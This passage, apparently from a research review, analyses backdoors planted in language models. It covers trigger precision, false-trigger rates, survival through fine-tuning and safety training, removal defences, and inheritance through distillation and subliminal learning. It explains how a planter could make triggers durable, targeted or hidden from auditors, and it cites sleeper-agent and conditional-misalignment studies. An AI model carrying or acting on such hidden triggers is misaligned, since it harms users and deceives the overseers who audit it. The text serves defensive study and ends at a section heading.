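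Coding style also identifies a group of programmers rather than an individual. Tran and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn a particular programmer's style from public code, but they tested only widely used styles. A clue in the input may also have little effect on a model's output. Before the researchers altered the Qwen model, its output hardly changed with the style of the surrounding code.

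### Learning the wrong condition

A developer who plants a trigger intends one condition, but the model learns whichever condition best fits its training. The two conditions can give the same result on every training example and still differ on later inputs.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, shows how this happens even with a fixed phrase. He trained small models to flag malicious prompts, but to label them harmless if they cited a particular section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. He then tested 42 other phrases. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the backdoor activated 96 percent of the time on citations of any RFC, but only 17 percent of the time on similar citations of other standards. The model had learned a broader trigger than the exact phrase, based mainly on the letters "RFC".

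A Llama model trained with the same trigger learned to respond to a different part of it. The backdoor fired 90 percent of the time on phrases that began with the word "per", including one unrelated to standards, and 5 percent of the time on the other phrases. When Lelle used a longer trigger made of common words, the Qwen model learned a much narrower condition that did not generalize to any other category of phrase, but the attack success rate fell to 79 percent.

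A planter therefore can't tell from the trigger alone what a model has learned. A model meant to recognise one bank might learn to recognise any bank, or any system prompt that mentions compliance. It might also confuse two companies with the same name, since Delta is both an airline and a maker of taps. Or it might instead learn the exact wording that the planter expected in the bank's system prompt, and then do nothing because the bank's engineers worded it differently.

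A trigger keyed to coding style can fire on similar styles. When Tran and colleagues changed parts of the Yapf style, a smaller model's attack success rate for the first flaw fell only from about 97 to 91 percent. They treat this as robustness, and it would help a planter whose target had customised the formatter. But the payload would also reach other people whose style resembles the target's.

Less distinctive styles caused more leakage. When the trigger was Google's Python style, the model wrote the system-command flaw for 84.1 percent of triggered prompts and 54.3 percent of untriggered prompts. The original model wrote it for 18.1 percent of the untriggered prompts. The untriggered prompts also contained unformatted code, so the rates in the table don't show how often the Yapf model would write flawed code when given code in another popular style.

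Training a model on near misses, which are inputs that resemble its trigger, can make the trigger more precise. In some settings, adversarial training meant to remove the hidden behaviour from the *Sleeper Agents* models made them better at recognising the real trigger. A developer could do the same with any near misses it thinks to include.

### What a small error rate does

Even a low false-trigger rate is a serious problem when the target is small. Let q be the share of all prompts that come from the target, a the attack success rate and f the false-trigger rate. The share of firings that reach the target is

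q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × f).

The averages from *Sleeper Cell* are a = 0.996 and f = 0.007. If one prompt in 100,000 came from the target, only about one firing in 700 (0.0014) would reach the target. In 10 million prompts, the payload would appear on nearly all of the target's 100 prompts and on about 70,000 prompts from other people.

Each of those false firings could lead someone to discover the trigger. If we assume, for illustration, that only one in 10,000 prompted an investigation, the planter could expect about seven investigations, and the chance of at least one would be 99.9 percent.

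Half of the firings would reach the target only if f were about as small as q, or one in 100,000. The 10 million prompts would then produce about 100 false firings, and the chance of an investigation would fall to 1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that f is this low, the planter would have to test about 300,000 clean prompts without a false firing, and those prompts would have to resemble what users will ask after release.

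The 0.7 percent figure may be too high for a general-purpose model. It comes from a small agent and from prompts that all invited a terminal command, which most people's requests don't. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a lower rate of at most 0.06 percent, but even a rate of 0.06 percent would produce about 60 false firings for each one that reached the target.

False firings also cluster. If a model misclassifies one company's system prompt as the target's, it may do so on every request that company sends. This could help the planter, because fewer organisations would be affected, but each would see the payload repeatedly and could easily reproduce it.

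The false-trigger rate a planter can tolerate also depends on the payload. A security flaw in generated code can pass for an accident, but nobody would think that of an agent sending passwords to a strange server. In *Poison with Style*, false firings raised the rate of the first flaw on relevant real code from 3.4 to 5.8 percent. With 618 scripts, a gap of that size is only about twice what chance would typically produce, and a user of an original developer's model would have no clean version to compare it with. A planter who doesn't mind putting flaws into strangers' code could therefore tolerate a much higher false-trigger rate. However, the model would then write less secure code for everyone, which independent testers can measure without knowing the trigger.

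Large groups are much easier to target. If 5 percent of prompts contained code in the Yapf style, about two thirds of firings would reach Yapf users, based on the rates for the first flaw on relevant real code and excluding flaws that the original model would have written anyway. That might be good enough for a government that wanted to weaken the software of a whole language community, but it would not be for one that wanted a way into a particular ministry.

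### Conditions that appear nowhere in the training data

A reviewer who searches the training data for examples of a model behaving badly under some unusual condition may miss a trigger, because models sometimes respond to conditions that were never in the data.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a dataset made up entirely of recipes, in which only the recipes with fish contained a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions, but it gave some when the researchers changed the questions to mention the sea or fishing. Its answers were harmful 8.7 percent of the time for a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent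 of the time for one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

The effects were larger with insecure code. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations gave harmful answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in standard tests. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate exceeded 20 percent for several mixtures, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming. The effect also appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, so it isn't confined to small models.

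Several of the same researchers published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* in 2025. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, one experiment trained GPT-4.1 on questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. These questions all asked for the same distinctive answer format. After training, the model normally identified itself as ChatGPT, but when a prompt asked for that format, it took on Hitler's character and gave harmful answers on other subjects, even though the training data contained no such harmful behaviour.

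The 2026 experiments added a system prompt during training, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", to discourage the models from adopting the persona at other times. This mostly worked without a system prompt. But when the distinctive format appeared together with the training prompt, the models called themselves Hitler nearly 100 percent of the time. Some also did so with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was zero in some models and 90 percent in others, although they differed only in random seed.

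*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tested nine categories of system prompt to find more of these "surprising backdoors". Prompts that shared a keyword or a structure with the training prompt were among those that triggered the behaviour. The paper cautions that a system prompt can change the behaviour of a model even without fine-tuning, so a test has to subtract that effect.

Someone reviewing the data would have seen the poisonous recipes and the insecure code, but could easily have assumed the damage would stay within cooking or programming. The Hitler data would be harder to judge because each answer, such as a favourite composer, is harmless alone, and the pattern appears only when someone reads the answers together. Searching for the trigger would not help in either case if it was a fishing trip or an instruction that nobody wrote during training. Dubiński and colleagues think that people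 who don't know about the harmful data are unlikely to guess the cues, and that searching all possible triggers may be impractical.

A developer could exploit this to hide a trigger from its own staff, or from auditors who ask to see the data, but it would give up a good deal of control over the trigger. In the fishing experiment, harmful answers were infrequent and often blatant, and which related prompts produced them was a matter of chance. The developer could train several models and keep the one that behaved as intended, but nobody has shown that this would produce a precise and useful trigger.

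These conditional behaviours can also arise by accident when a developer mixes bad data with good, so finding one in a released model does not show that someone planted it.

### What would settle the question

An informative test would start with an open-weight model of frontier size and a fictional organisation as the target. One team would plant the trigger, and another would write the organisation's system prompts, code and requests without telling the first team their exact form, since someone planting a real trigger wouldn't know it either. The payload would have to be a flaw that varies between programs, and people would have to check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.

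Most of the testing effort should go into prompts that are not meant to trigger the payload. Yan and colleagues wrote "contrast" questions of the same type as their test questions but about a different topic. The equivalent here would be prompts about competitors, subsidiaries, suppliers and companies with similar names, along with several hundred thousand ordinary requests from many countries. Running all of these prompts on the unaltered model too would show which flaws it writes even without the payload.

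An attack success rate above 90 percent and a false-trigger rate near one in 100,000 would show that a developer can target a single organisation. If several capable teams tried and the payload still activated for one in a thousand users outside the target, the sceptics' view of targeted triggers would be much stronger. Researchers could answer the question without giving anyone a working trigger by publishing the error rates but not the weights or the training data.

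## Whether a planted trigger survives fine-tuning

Users often fine-tune an open-weight model before they rely on it, so a planted trigger has to survive training that the developer didn't choose. In published experiments, some triggers vanished after one round of fine-tuning, while others remained almost fully effective. Much of the difference seems to depend on how firmly the developer trained in the behaviour and whether the user's training happens to work against it.

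### Why later training may leave the behaviour alone

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to improve its performance on the user's examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the model doesn't produce the payload during training, so training doesn't directly penalize it. The hidden behaviour can still fade, because it depends on weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and changing those weights may disrupt it.

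Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with an approximation. Let L measure how unlikely the model is to produce the payload when the trigger is present, so that a low L means a strong trigger. Let g₁ be the gradient of L, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises L fastest, and let g₂ be the gradient of the model's error on the user's ordinary examples. One small training step of size η on those examples changes L by about

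−η (g₁ · g₂).

Ordinary training strengthens the trigger if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, because the product is then positive and L falls, and weakens it if they point in opposing directions. Both gradients change as training continues, so the formula cannot predict the result of thousands of steps.

The trigger's initial strength also affects whether it survives. Two models can both produce the payload on every test prompt, but the one that gives it a much higher probability can lose more of that probability before the payload stops appearing. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a model in which the two gradients agreed to about the same degree. After the same ordinary fine-tuning, the weakest versions still responded to the trigger 23 percent of the time, and the strongest up to 95 percent. A developer working on its own model has plenty of time to strengthen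 a trigger before release.

This reasoning assumes that the user's data doesn't contain the trigger, which is likely for a rare string but not for a trigger that appears in the target's ordinary work. If the trigger is a company's own code and the company fine-tunes the model on it, many training examples will pair the trigger with a normal answer and directly correct the hidden behaviour. A trigger aimed at one customer may therefore be least likely to survive in that customer's fine-tuned copy.

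*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on how much correction it takes to remove a trigger. The researchers trained models to give a wrong label when the input reached a certain length, but mixed in some correctly labelled examples of triggering length. With 100 of these instead of 20, the attack success rate fell from 97 to 78 percent when the trigger was one exact length, but only from 98 to 95 percent when it was any length above a threshold. The researchers added these examples while planting the trigger, not afterwards, so the test doesn't show how many a company would need to remove an existing trigger.

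### Measuring persistence

Persistence can be expressed as a ratio:

persistence = attack success rate after the change ÷ attack success rate before it.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure, which is hard to interpret without the attack success rates before and after clean training. In the paper's smallest model, one trigger's success rate fell from 100 to 70 percent after a single round of clean training, so its persistence was 70 percent. Another trigger, planted by editing the weights directly, also had a persistence of 70 percent, but its success rate fell from 69 to 48 percent. In a different model, the rate rose from 49 to 55 percent, a ratio of 112 percent, which the published table gives as 100.

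Zhan and colleagues measured each rate on only 100 triggered prompts, so a result of 8 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 percent.

A trigger that rarely works after fine-tuning can still be dangerous. If it works 8 percent of the time and the user makes 30 independent requests that contain it, the chance of at least one payload is 1 − 0.92^30, or about 92 percent. But a planter usually needs more than a payload. In the worked example of a target that makes 50 triggered requests, a trigger that worked 90 percent of the time gave about a 75 percent chance of at least one break-in. At 8 percent, the chance would be about 11 percent.

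### Repeated fine-tuning in small models

Cui and colleagues studied three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models labelled text as positive or negative, and the trigger made them refuse with a fixed sentence. To simulate an unsuspecting user, the researchers fine-tuned each model first on clean examples of the same task, and then on mathematics and programming problems, with some labelling examples included so that the model would not forget the old task.

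The table shows the attack success rate at release, after the first round and after the second.

| Model | Ordinary fixed-token trigger | Trigger planted by editing weights | Trigger built to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100%, 70%, under 30% | 69%, 48%, 51% | 100%, 100%, 99% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87%, 4%, 2% | 49%, 53%, 55% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46%, 0%, 0% | 53%, 54%, 52% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

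The paper gives a typical loss of 50 to 70 percent for existing methods after several rounds of fine-tuning, but individual results vary much more widely. In the two larger models, the first round almost eliminated the ordinary trigger. The triggers planted by editing weights lasted much better, but they had worked only about half the time to begin with.

Cui and colleagues attribute the durability of the third kind to agreement between the two training signals. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement was 0.20 for an ordinary trigger that dropped to 70 percent and 0.60 for the one built to last. Zhan's approximation would predict no loss for either trigger, since both figures are positive. However, Cui and colleagues measured agreement at the model's last layer rather than across all its weights, so the figures are only a rough guide.

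The durable trigger also worked better when the user included labelling examples in the second round to preserve the old task. When the researchers left those examples out, the 1.5-billion-parameter model became worse at labelling, and the trigger's success rate fell to 67 percent. A company with no interest in the task the planter used to build the trigger might therefore weaken the trigger without trying.

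Making the trigger durable may also have made this model less capable. After both rounds, it solved 41 percent of the mathematics problems, while a clean model with the same training solved 59 percent. A user with a clean model for comparison would notice the difference. The trigger was an artificial string selected for its durability, so the experiment does not show that a developer could make a trigger of its own choosing, such as a customer's codebase, last as long.

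Wen and colleagues found that their length trigger partly survived fine-tuning. They trained a model on programming tasks to reveal its confidential system prompt when the input was long enough, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40 percent. The model sorted 91.55 percent of articles correctly, almost the same as the 91.68 percent for a model that never had the trigger, so a company that tested only the new task would have seen nothing wrong. Some of the news articles were probably long enough to activate the trigger, and training on their normal labels may have helped weaken it.

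### Retraining a coding agent

Zhan and colleagues tested coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, which are closer to commercial practice than models that label short texts. The trigger was a comment in the code that the agent read, and the payload was a command that uploaded a file of credentials to an attacker's server. The researchers fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean examples of successful software work for about five passes, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 software tasks.

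| Model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Version built to last, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all the weakening of the ordinary trigger, and the changes during reinforcement learning are well within the sampling error. In a second test, where the trigger appeared near the start of the agent's work, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate doubled from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 prompts that could be chance. Reinforcement learning probably had little effect on the trigger because it grades the model's own attempts. If the tasks never contain the trigger, the model never tries to upload the credentials and receives no penalty for it.

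More fine-tuning weakened the trigger, but the size of the effect depended on the data. Another 3,100 training steps on the same examples reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20 to 17 percent. From about that point, 3,100 steps on new examples reduced it to 2 percent. This suggests that new examples can keep weakening the trigger after repeated ones have stopped affecting it. But the new examples were failed attempts at software tasks, while the original ones were successful, so novelty may not be the whole explanation. Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether the model remained useful after this extra training.

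A trigger may also survive better when the data used to plant it overlaps with the fine-tuning data. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the two partly overlapped, the ordinary trigger kept a success rate of 40 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 percent in the 3-billion-parameter one. When the researchers kept the software tasks separate, the rates were 20 and 8 percent. A developer that can guess what its users will train on might therefore be able to plant a more durable trigger.

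The results for the largest model need particular caution, because planting the trigger badly damaged it. The original model solved 101 of 300 software problems on a standard benchmark. The altered version solved 20, and later training did not restore its performance. Such a damaged model would be a poor product and would obviously attract suspicion. Other experiments have planted triggers with little loss of performance, but it isn't clear that a trigger planted in this model with so little damage would have been equally persistent.

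Even these experiments involve much less retraining than some companies do. Cursor built its Composer 2 model by continuing the pretraining of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, fine-tuning it briefly and then applying large-scale reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining exposes a model to far more varied text than 5,000 examples of software work, so it has more chances to disturb a trigger. But Kimi K2.5 is much larger than any of Zhan's models, and nobody knows whether size makes a trigger more durable. In Zhan's experiment, the ordinary trigger survived best in the middle-sized model.

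Some triggers planted in agents have survived fine-tuning much better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes BadAgent, an experiment on three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. The triggers made agents download malware or buy a product chosen by the attacker, and they generally still worked more than 90 percent of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. The experimenters had poisoned a large part of the models' task-specific training data, which may have made the triggers unusually strong.

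### Safety training

Developers and users also train models to refuse harmful requests. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, several kinds of safety training did not reliably remove planted triggers from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* models.

Safety training should work best when it directly contradicts the payload. Sanderson and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. Their trigger made models comply with harmful requests, and clean preference training, which rewards refusals, almost eliminated it. But a direct conflict isn't always enough. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested five models that gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a secret keyword. After preference training towards harmless answers, all five still gave harmful answers when the keyword was present, and one of the triggers had become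 stronger.

The difference may come from when the models learned their triggers. Sanderson's models learned theirs during instruction tuning, while the other five learned theirs during reinforcement learning from human preferences, which resembles the training that later failed to remove those triggers. The two experiments also used different models and data, so this is only one possible explanation. A payload such as slightly insecure code would probably survive this kind of training better than open compliance with harmful requests, because ordinary safety examples are mostly unrelated to such code.

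### Behaviour that emerges after later training

Some planted behaviour is weak at first and becomes stronger with further training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, models seldom produced the payload immediately after pretraining, because they had not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. Clean instruction tuning taught them that format, and the hidden behaviour then appeared.

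Later training stages had little effect. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, the researchers used file paths containing a company's name as one trigger. Its attack success rate was 92.0 percent after instruction tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. Another trigger, a rare string, had much lower success rates of 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 percent after the same stages.

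These figures are not directly comparable with Zhan's, because they count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the payload. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, a rate of 92.7 percent over 32 attempts would mean

p = 1 − (1 − 0.927)^(1/32) ≈ 0.08.

The true average is at least about 8 percent, and it could be higher because some prompts may work much more often than others. Counting 32 attempts makes sense for a planter who needs only one success and expects the model to encounter the trigger often, but less sense for one who has a single chance to reach an important target.

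An auditor who tested only the base model would have underestimated this trigger. Developers often release base models for others to fine-tune, so a developer could let its users unknowingly complete the process. But the behaviour emerged here because the models had learned to act as agents. The experiment does not show that a developer could tie a payload to fine-tuning itself, so that the model stayed harmless until a customer trained it on something else.

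Compressing a model also changes its weights. A simple method rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values, so if neighbouring values are s apart, no weight moves by more than s/2. The developer can predict the effects of compression better than those of fine-tuning, which depend on data it hasn't seen. Before release, it can run the public compression tools on its model and check whether the trigger still works. In principle, the developer could also use this predictability to plant a behaviour that appears only in compressed copies, which a test of the full-precision weights would miss.

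### Removing a trigger deliberately

Users who suspect a planted trigger can try to remove it instead of relying on ordinary fine-tuning. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes two main approaches. One trains the model further on clean data, and the other, pruning, switches off the few components that appear to carry the hidden behaviour. Neither has the guarantees that theorists have proved for simpler functions, but both can be used on real language models.

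A small amount of clean training may do little to remove a planted trigger. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, planted triggers that made two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters either insult the user or refuse to help. They then fine-tuned the models on 128 clean examples. In the smaller model, the success rate of the insult attack fell only from 96 to 91 percent when the trigger was an inserted sentence, but from 84 to 2 percent when the trigger was text rewritten in the style of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

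The clean examples came from an older OpenAI model, so their style may have been close enough to the second trigger for training on them to remove it directly. That would support the idea that broad triggers are easier to remove by accident, because ordinary data is more likely to overlap with them. However, when the payload was a refusal, the style trigger in the smaller model still worked half the time.

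Kim and Lee's own defence was much more successful. The defender plants several harmless triggers during instruction tuning, which encourages the model to handle all triggers similarly, and then trains the model to ignore them. In the two larger models, this reduced the attacker's success rate to below 4 percent in every test, and accuracy on ordinary instructions fell by less than 7 percent. However, the defence was sensitive to its settings. In a smaller model, using six defensive triggers instead of four left the attacker's success rate between 39 and 97 percent. The defender must also control the training stage in which the poisoned data enters, so someone who downloads a finished model can't use this defence.

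*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that may already contain a trigger. The defender plants a known trigger with the payload they fear, then trains the model to respond normally to it. Different triggers with the same kind of payload cause similar changes inside a model, so removing the known trigger also weakens the unknown one. This worked against three types of attack, but the defender has to guess the kind of payload correctly.

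Latent adversarial training also requires the defender to have a rough idea of the payload, but not of the trigger. The defender alters the model's internal activations until the bad behaviour appears, instead of searching for words that cause it, and then trains the model to behave well despite the alteration. The 2024 paper used this method on the five models that ordinary preference training had failed to fix, with a second model scoring how harmless their answers were.

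For one of the five models, the average score with the trigger present was −12.9. Ordinary preference training raised it to −8.7, and the latent method raised it to 2.7, compared with 4.3 when the trigger was absent. The latent method also gave much better results than preference training alone for the other models, but one of them scored 0.0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it, so some of the hidden behaviour may have remained. Scores on a general-knowledge test were less than one point lower with the latent method than with ordinary preference training.

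Removal becomes more precise once someone has found the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare the model's internal activations with and without the trigger to estimate a direction associated with the hidden behaviour, then edit the weights to suppress that direction. The method requires no further training, clean reference model or poisoned data, and it reduced the success rate of code-injection attacks to zero. It can't help while the trigger remains secret, but after a public discovery users might be able to repair their models instead of replacing them.

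A single method may not work against every kind of trigger. In their review of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found in tests that defences designed for one stage of a model's lifecycle rarely worked against attacks from another, and that the results depended on the model and its earlier safety training.

Users also have trouble checking whether removal has worked. The researchers could measure their success because they knew the triggers, but a user who doesn't know the trigger sees normal behaviour before and after the attempted removal. The developer can test its trigger against every removal method published before release, but not against later ones.

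The payload may be easier to guess than the trigger. A trigger could be any of countless customers, dates or topics, but only a modest number of payloads would be valuable to a planter. Insecure code and credential theft are obvious candidates, and a company could train against both without knowing who might attack it or when. The published results don't show how well this would work for subtle security flaws, which vary from program to program and are harder to define than harmful answers or insults.

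### Testing realistic retraining

Zhan and colleagues say it is still unknown whether longer training, different data or a wider range of methods would completely eliminate their triggers. Researchers could answer this by extending the proposed test, in which one team plants two triggers in a frontier-sized open-weight model without lowering its benchmark scores. One is a semantic trigger aimed at a fictional company, and the other is a rare-string trigger for comparison.

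Other teams would then adapt the model for their own purposes, without knowing the triggers. Some would train a small adapter, while others would repeat the full sequence of continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One team should train on the fictional company's code, to test whether this removes a trigger aimed at that company. For comparison, every team should also give the same training to an unaltered copy of the model.

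The researchers would measure the attack success rate on at least 1,000 triggered prompts after each stage, and again after compression. If the payload never appeared in 1,000 independent prompts, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 0.3 percent. If every trigger fell that low under heavy retraining while the model remained useful, the developer's best targets would be companies that use the model nearly unchanged. If the semantic trigger still worked more than half the time after the fictional company had trained the model on its own code, users could not rely on their own training to protect them.

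## Whether a planted trigger passes to distilled models

Distillation trains another model, the student, on the released model's outputs without copying its weights, so a trigger can reach the student only through those outputs. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from the released weights, which may already contain the trigger.

### What the student learns from

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one. In distillation on text alone, the student sees only the tokens that the teacher picked. In distillation on full output probabilities, it sees the teacher's probability for every token at every position, and training reduces

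Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / s(v)),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, s(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero only when the two models agree completely. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read off its probabilities, but customers of a closed model usually get only text.

A student trained on its teacher's output probabilities can learn tendencies that rarely show up in the teacher's text. Suppose a teacher refuses one in 10,000 ordinary requests, but three in 10,000 when the prompt is loosely related to its trigger. The text of 5,000 answers to such related prompts would contain one or two refusals, too few for a student to learn from, while the probabilities would reflect the higher refusal rate in every answer. Because text is a random sample from the same probabilities, a student could in principle learn the same tendency from text, but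 it might need far more data.

A student probably won't inherit a trigger that never occurs in the distillation prompts. If the teacher answers all of those prompts exactly as a clean model would, the student gets the same training data it would have gotten from the clean model. For the trigger to pass to the student, it must either occur in the prompts or affect the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts, at least slightly.

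If a share q of prompts contain the trigger, the expected number in N prompts is N × q. With invented shares, a million prompts would give:

| Trigger | Share of prompts | Expected number in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Rare phrase | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |
| One customer's name | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Common topic | 1 in 200 | 5,000 |

The rare phrase has about a 0.1 percent chance of appearing even once. The topic appears thousands of times, and if the trigger is reliable, the teacher produces the payload nearly every time.

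Accidental activations also enter the student's training data. If the trigger is the customer's name, even a false-trigger rate of 0.06 percent would again make accidental activations about 60 times as common as intended ones. The student might then learn to produce the payload occasionally for anyone.

### Which triggers pass

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six Llama 2 models that already had planted triggers. For each teacher, they trained a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 student on the teacher's full output probabilities, using the public Alpaca instruction set. The triggers were planted to make the teachers comply with harmful requests, but no student complied with more than 6 percent of the harmful requests that contained the trigger.

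This is weak evidence for five of the six, because their teachers complied only 10 to 37 percent of the time. The sixth is more convincing, since compliance fell from 93 percent in the teacher to 2 percent in the student. The trigger words were rare or absent in Alpaca.

The researchers then designed triggers to survive distillation, and these passed to students with attack success rates of up to about 60 percent. Triggers generally transfer better when ordinary prompts often contain something related to them. Each such prompt makes the payload slightly more probable in the teacher's output, and a student can learn from this even if the teacher never produces the payload. Transfer grew stronger as the researchers included more of these prompts in the data.

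The same approach gave mixed results in other models:

| Teacher and student | Payload | Student's rate with trigger | Student's rate without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Harmful answers | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Harmful answers | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Answers in French | 49.7% | 1.7% |
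| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Answers in French | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Answers in French | 68.6% | 3.3% |

De Muri and colleagues see good generalisation across model families, but the harmful-answer results only partly support this. The Mistral student was just as harmful without the trigger as with it, so it had become less safe in general but had not inherited the trigger. The French results are much better evidence, and show that a conditional behaviour can pass between models from different companies.

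A planter also has to guess which data users will choose for distillation. In one comparison with Llama 3 models, the attack succeeded 24 percent of the time with the dataset the planter had expected, but only 8 to 9 percent of the time with two others. Students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10 percent of the time without any trigger, so the results for those two datasets give no evidence that the trigger passed to the students.

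### Text against probabilities

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two kinds of distillation. Its Qwen and Gemma teachers almost always refused to answer when a trigger appeared. The students trained on 3,000 ordinary questions or 3,000 number sequences, none of which showed the triggered refusal.

Students trained on text refused 1.7 percent of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.2 percent for models with no distillation. Students trained on full probabilities refused 20 percent on average, with a high of 85.5 percent in a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. The highest rates again came from a trigger that had something in common with the ordinary questions.

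Even the students that inherited the refusal never used the teacher's exact sentence. This would be a problem for a planter whose payload had to contain an exact web address or command, but not for one who wanted the model to be unhelpful at a critical moment.

A planted trigger can pass to a student model trained only on the teacher's text if the training data includes triggered prompts. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, a study led from Alibaba, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) deliberately included the trigger in a small share of prompts. When 2 percent of the prompts contained it, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student trained only on the teacher's text complied with 57 percent of triggered harmful requests and 7 percent of untriggered ones.

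They found stronger transfer with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. With this method, the same student complied with 89 percent of triggered requests, but also with 16 percent of untriggered ones, which an ordinary safety test would probably catch. When only 0.5 percent of prompts contained the trigger, the attack success rate was between 32 and 72 percent across four teacher-student pairs. The largest pair was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student.

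The common topic in the worked example also makes up 0.5 percent of prompts, which would be within the range Fu and colleagues tested. The customer's name would be 500 times rarer. A semantic trigger based on a popular topic is therefore the most likely kind to be inherited, but it also exposes thousands of examples of the payload to anyone who reads the data. Readers might still miss insecure code or a subtle slant, but they would probably notice open compliance with harmful requests.

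A developer that does the distillation itself, as DeepSeek did with its specialist models, can avoid this difficulty because it chooses the prompts. It could include the trigger in as many prompts as necessary, or plant it in the distilled model afterward.

### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait could pass through data that seemed to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

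1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves an animal, such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without telling it about the animal.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it names the teacher's favourite more often than before.

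The effect appeared in the original experiments with several OpenAI models and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but it depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. For example, the preference for cats did not pass when GPT-4.1 produced the numbers and a Qwen model trained on them. This suggests that the numbers' effect depends on how the student's weights are already arranged, rather than on information about cats that any model could learn from them.

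Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for this. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that a small change Δ to those weights gave the teacher its trait. For a given prompt, let J be a matrix that describes how much each weight affects each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about

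η JᵀJΔ,

where η sets the size of the step. The dot product of this change with Δ shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If the two models start from different weights, the student has a different J, the two matrices no longer combine into a squared length, and the guarantee no longer holds.

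The argument covers one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands, and it does not establish how much of the trait the student will acquire. It also gives a reason to expect that triggers pass less easily than general preferences. The better a developer hides a trigger, the less it changes the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts. For a well-hidden trigger, |JΔ|² is therefore close to zero on those prompts, and the step moves the student only slightly toward acquiring the trigger.

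Researchers still disagree about what carries the trait in practice. One explanation is that it depends on a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would continue differently. Another is that the student learns a single direction in its internal activations with the same effect as the teacher's instruction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that students could pick up a preference by matching a small random part of the teacher's internal state, so the signal seems to be spread widely through the model.

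### Replications in 2026

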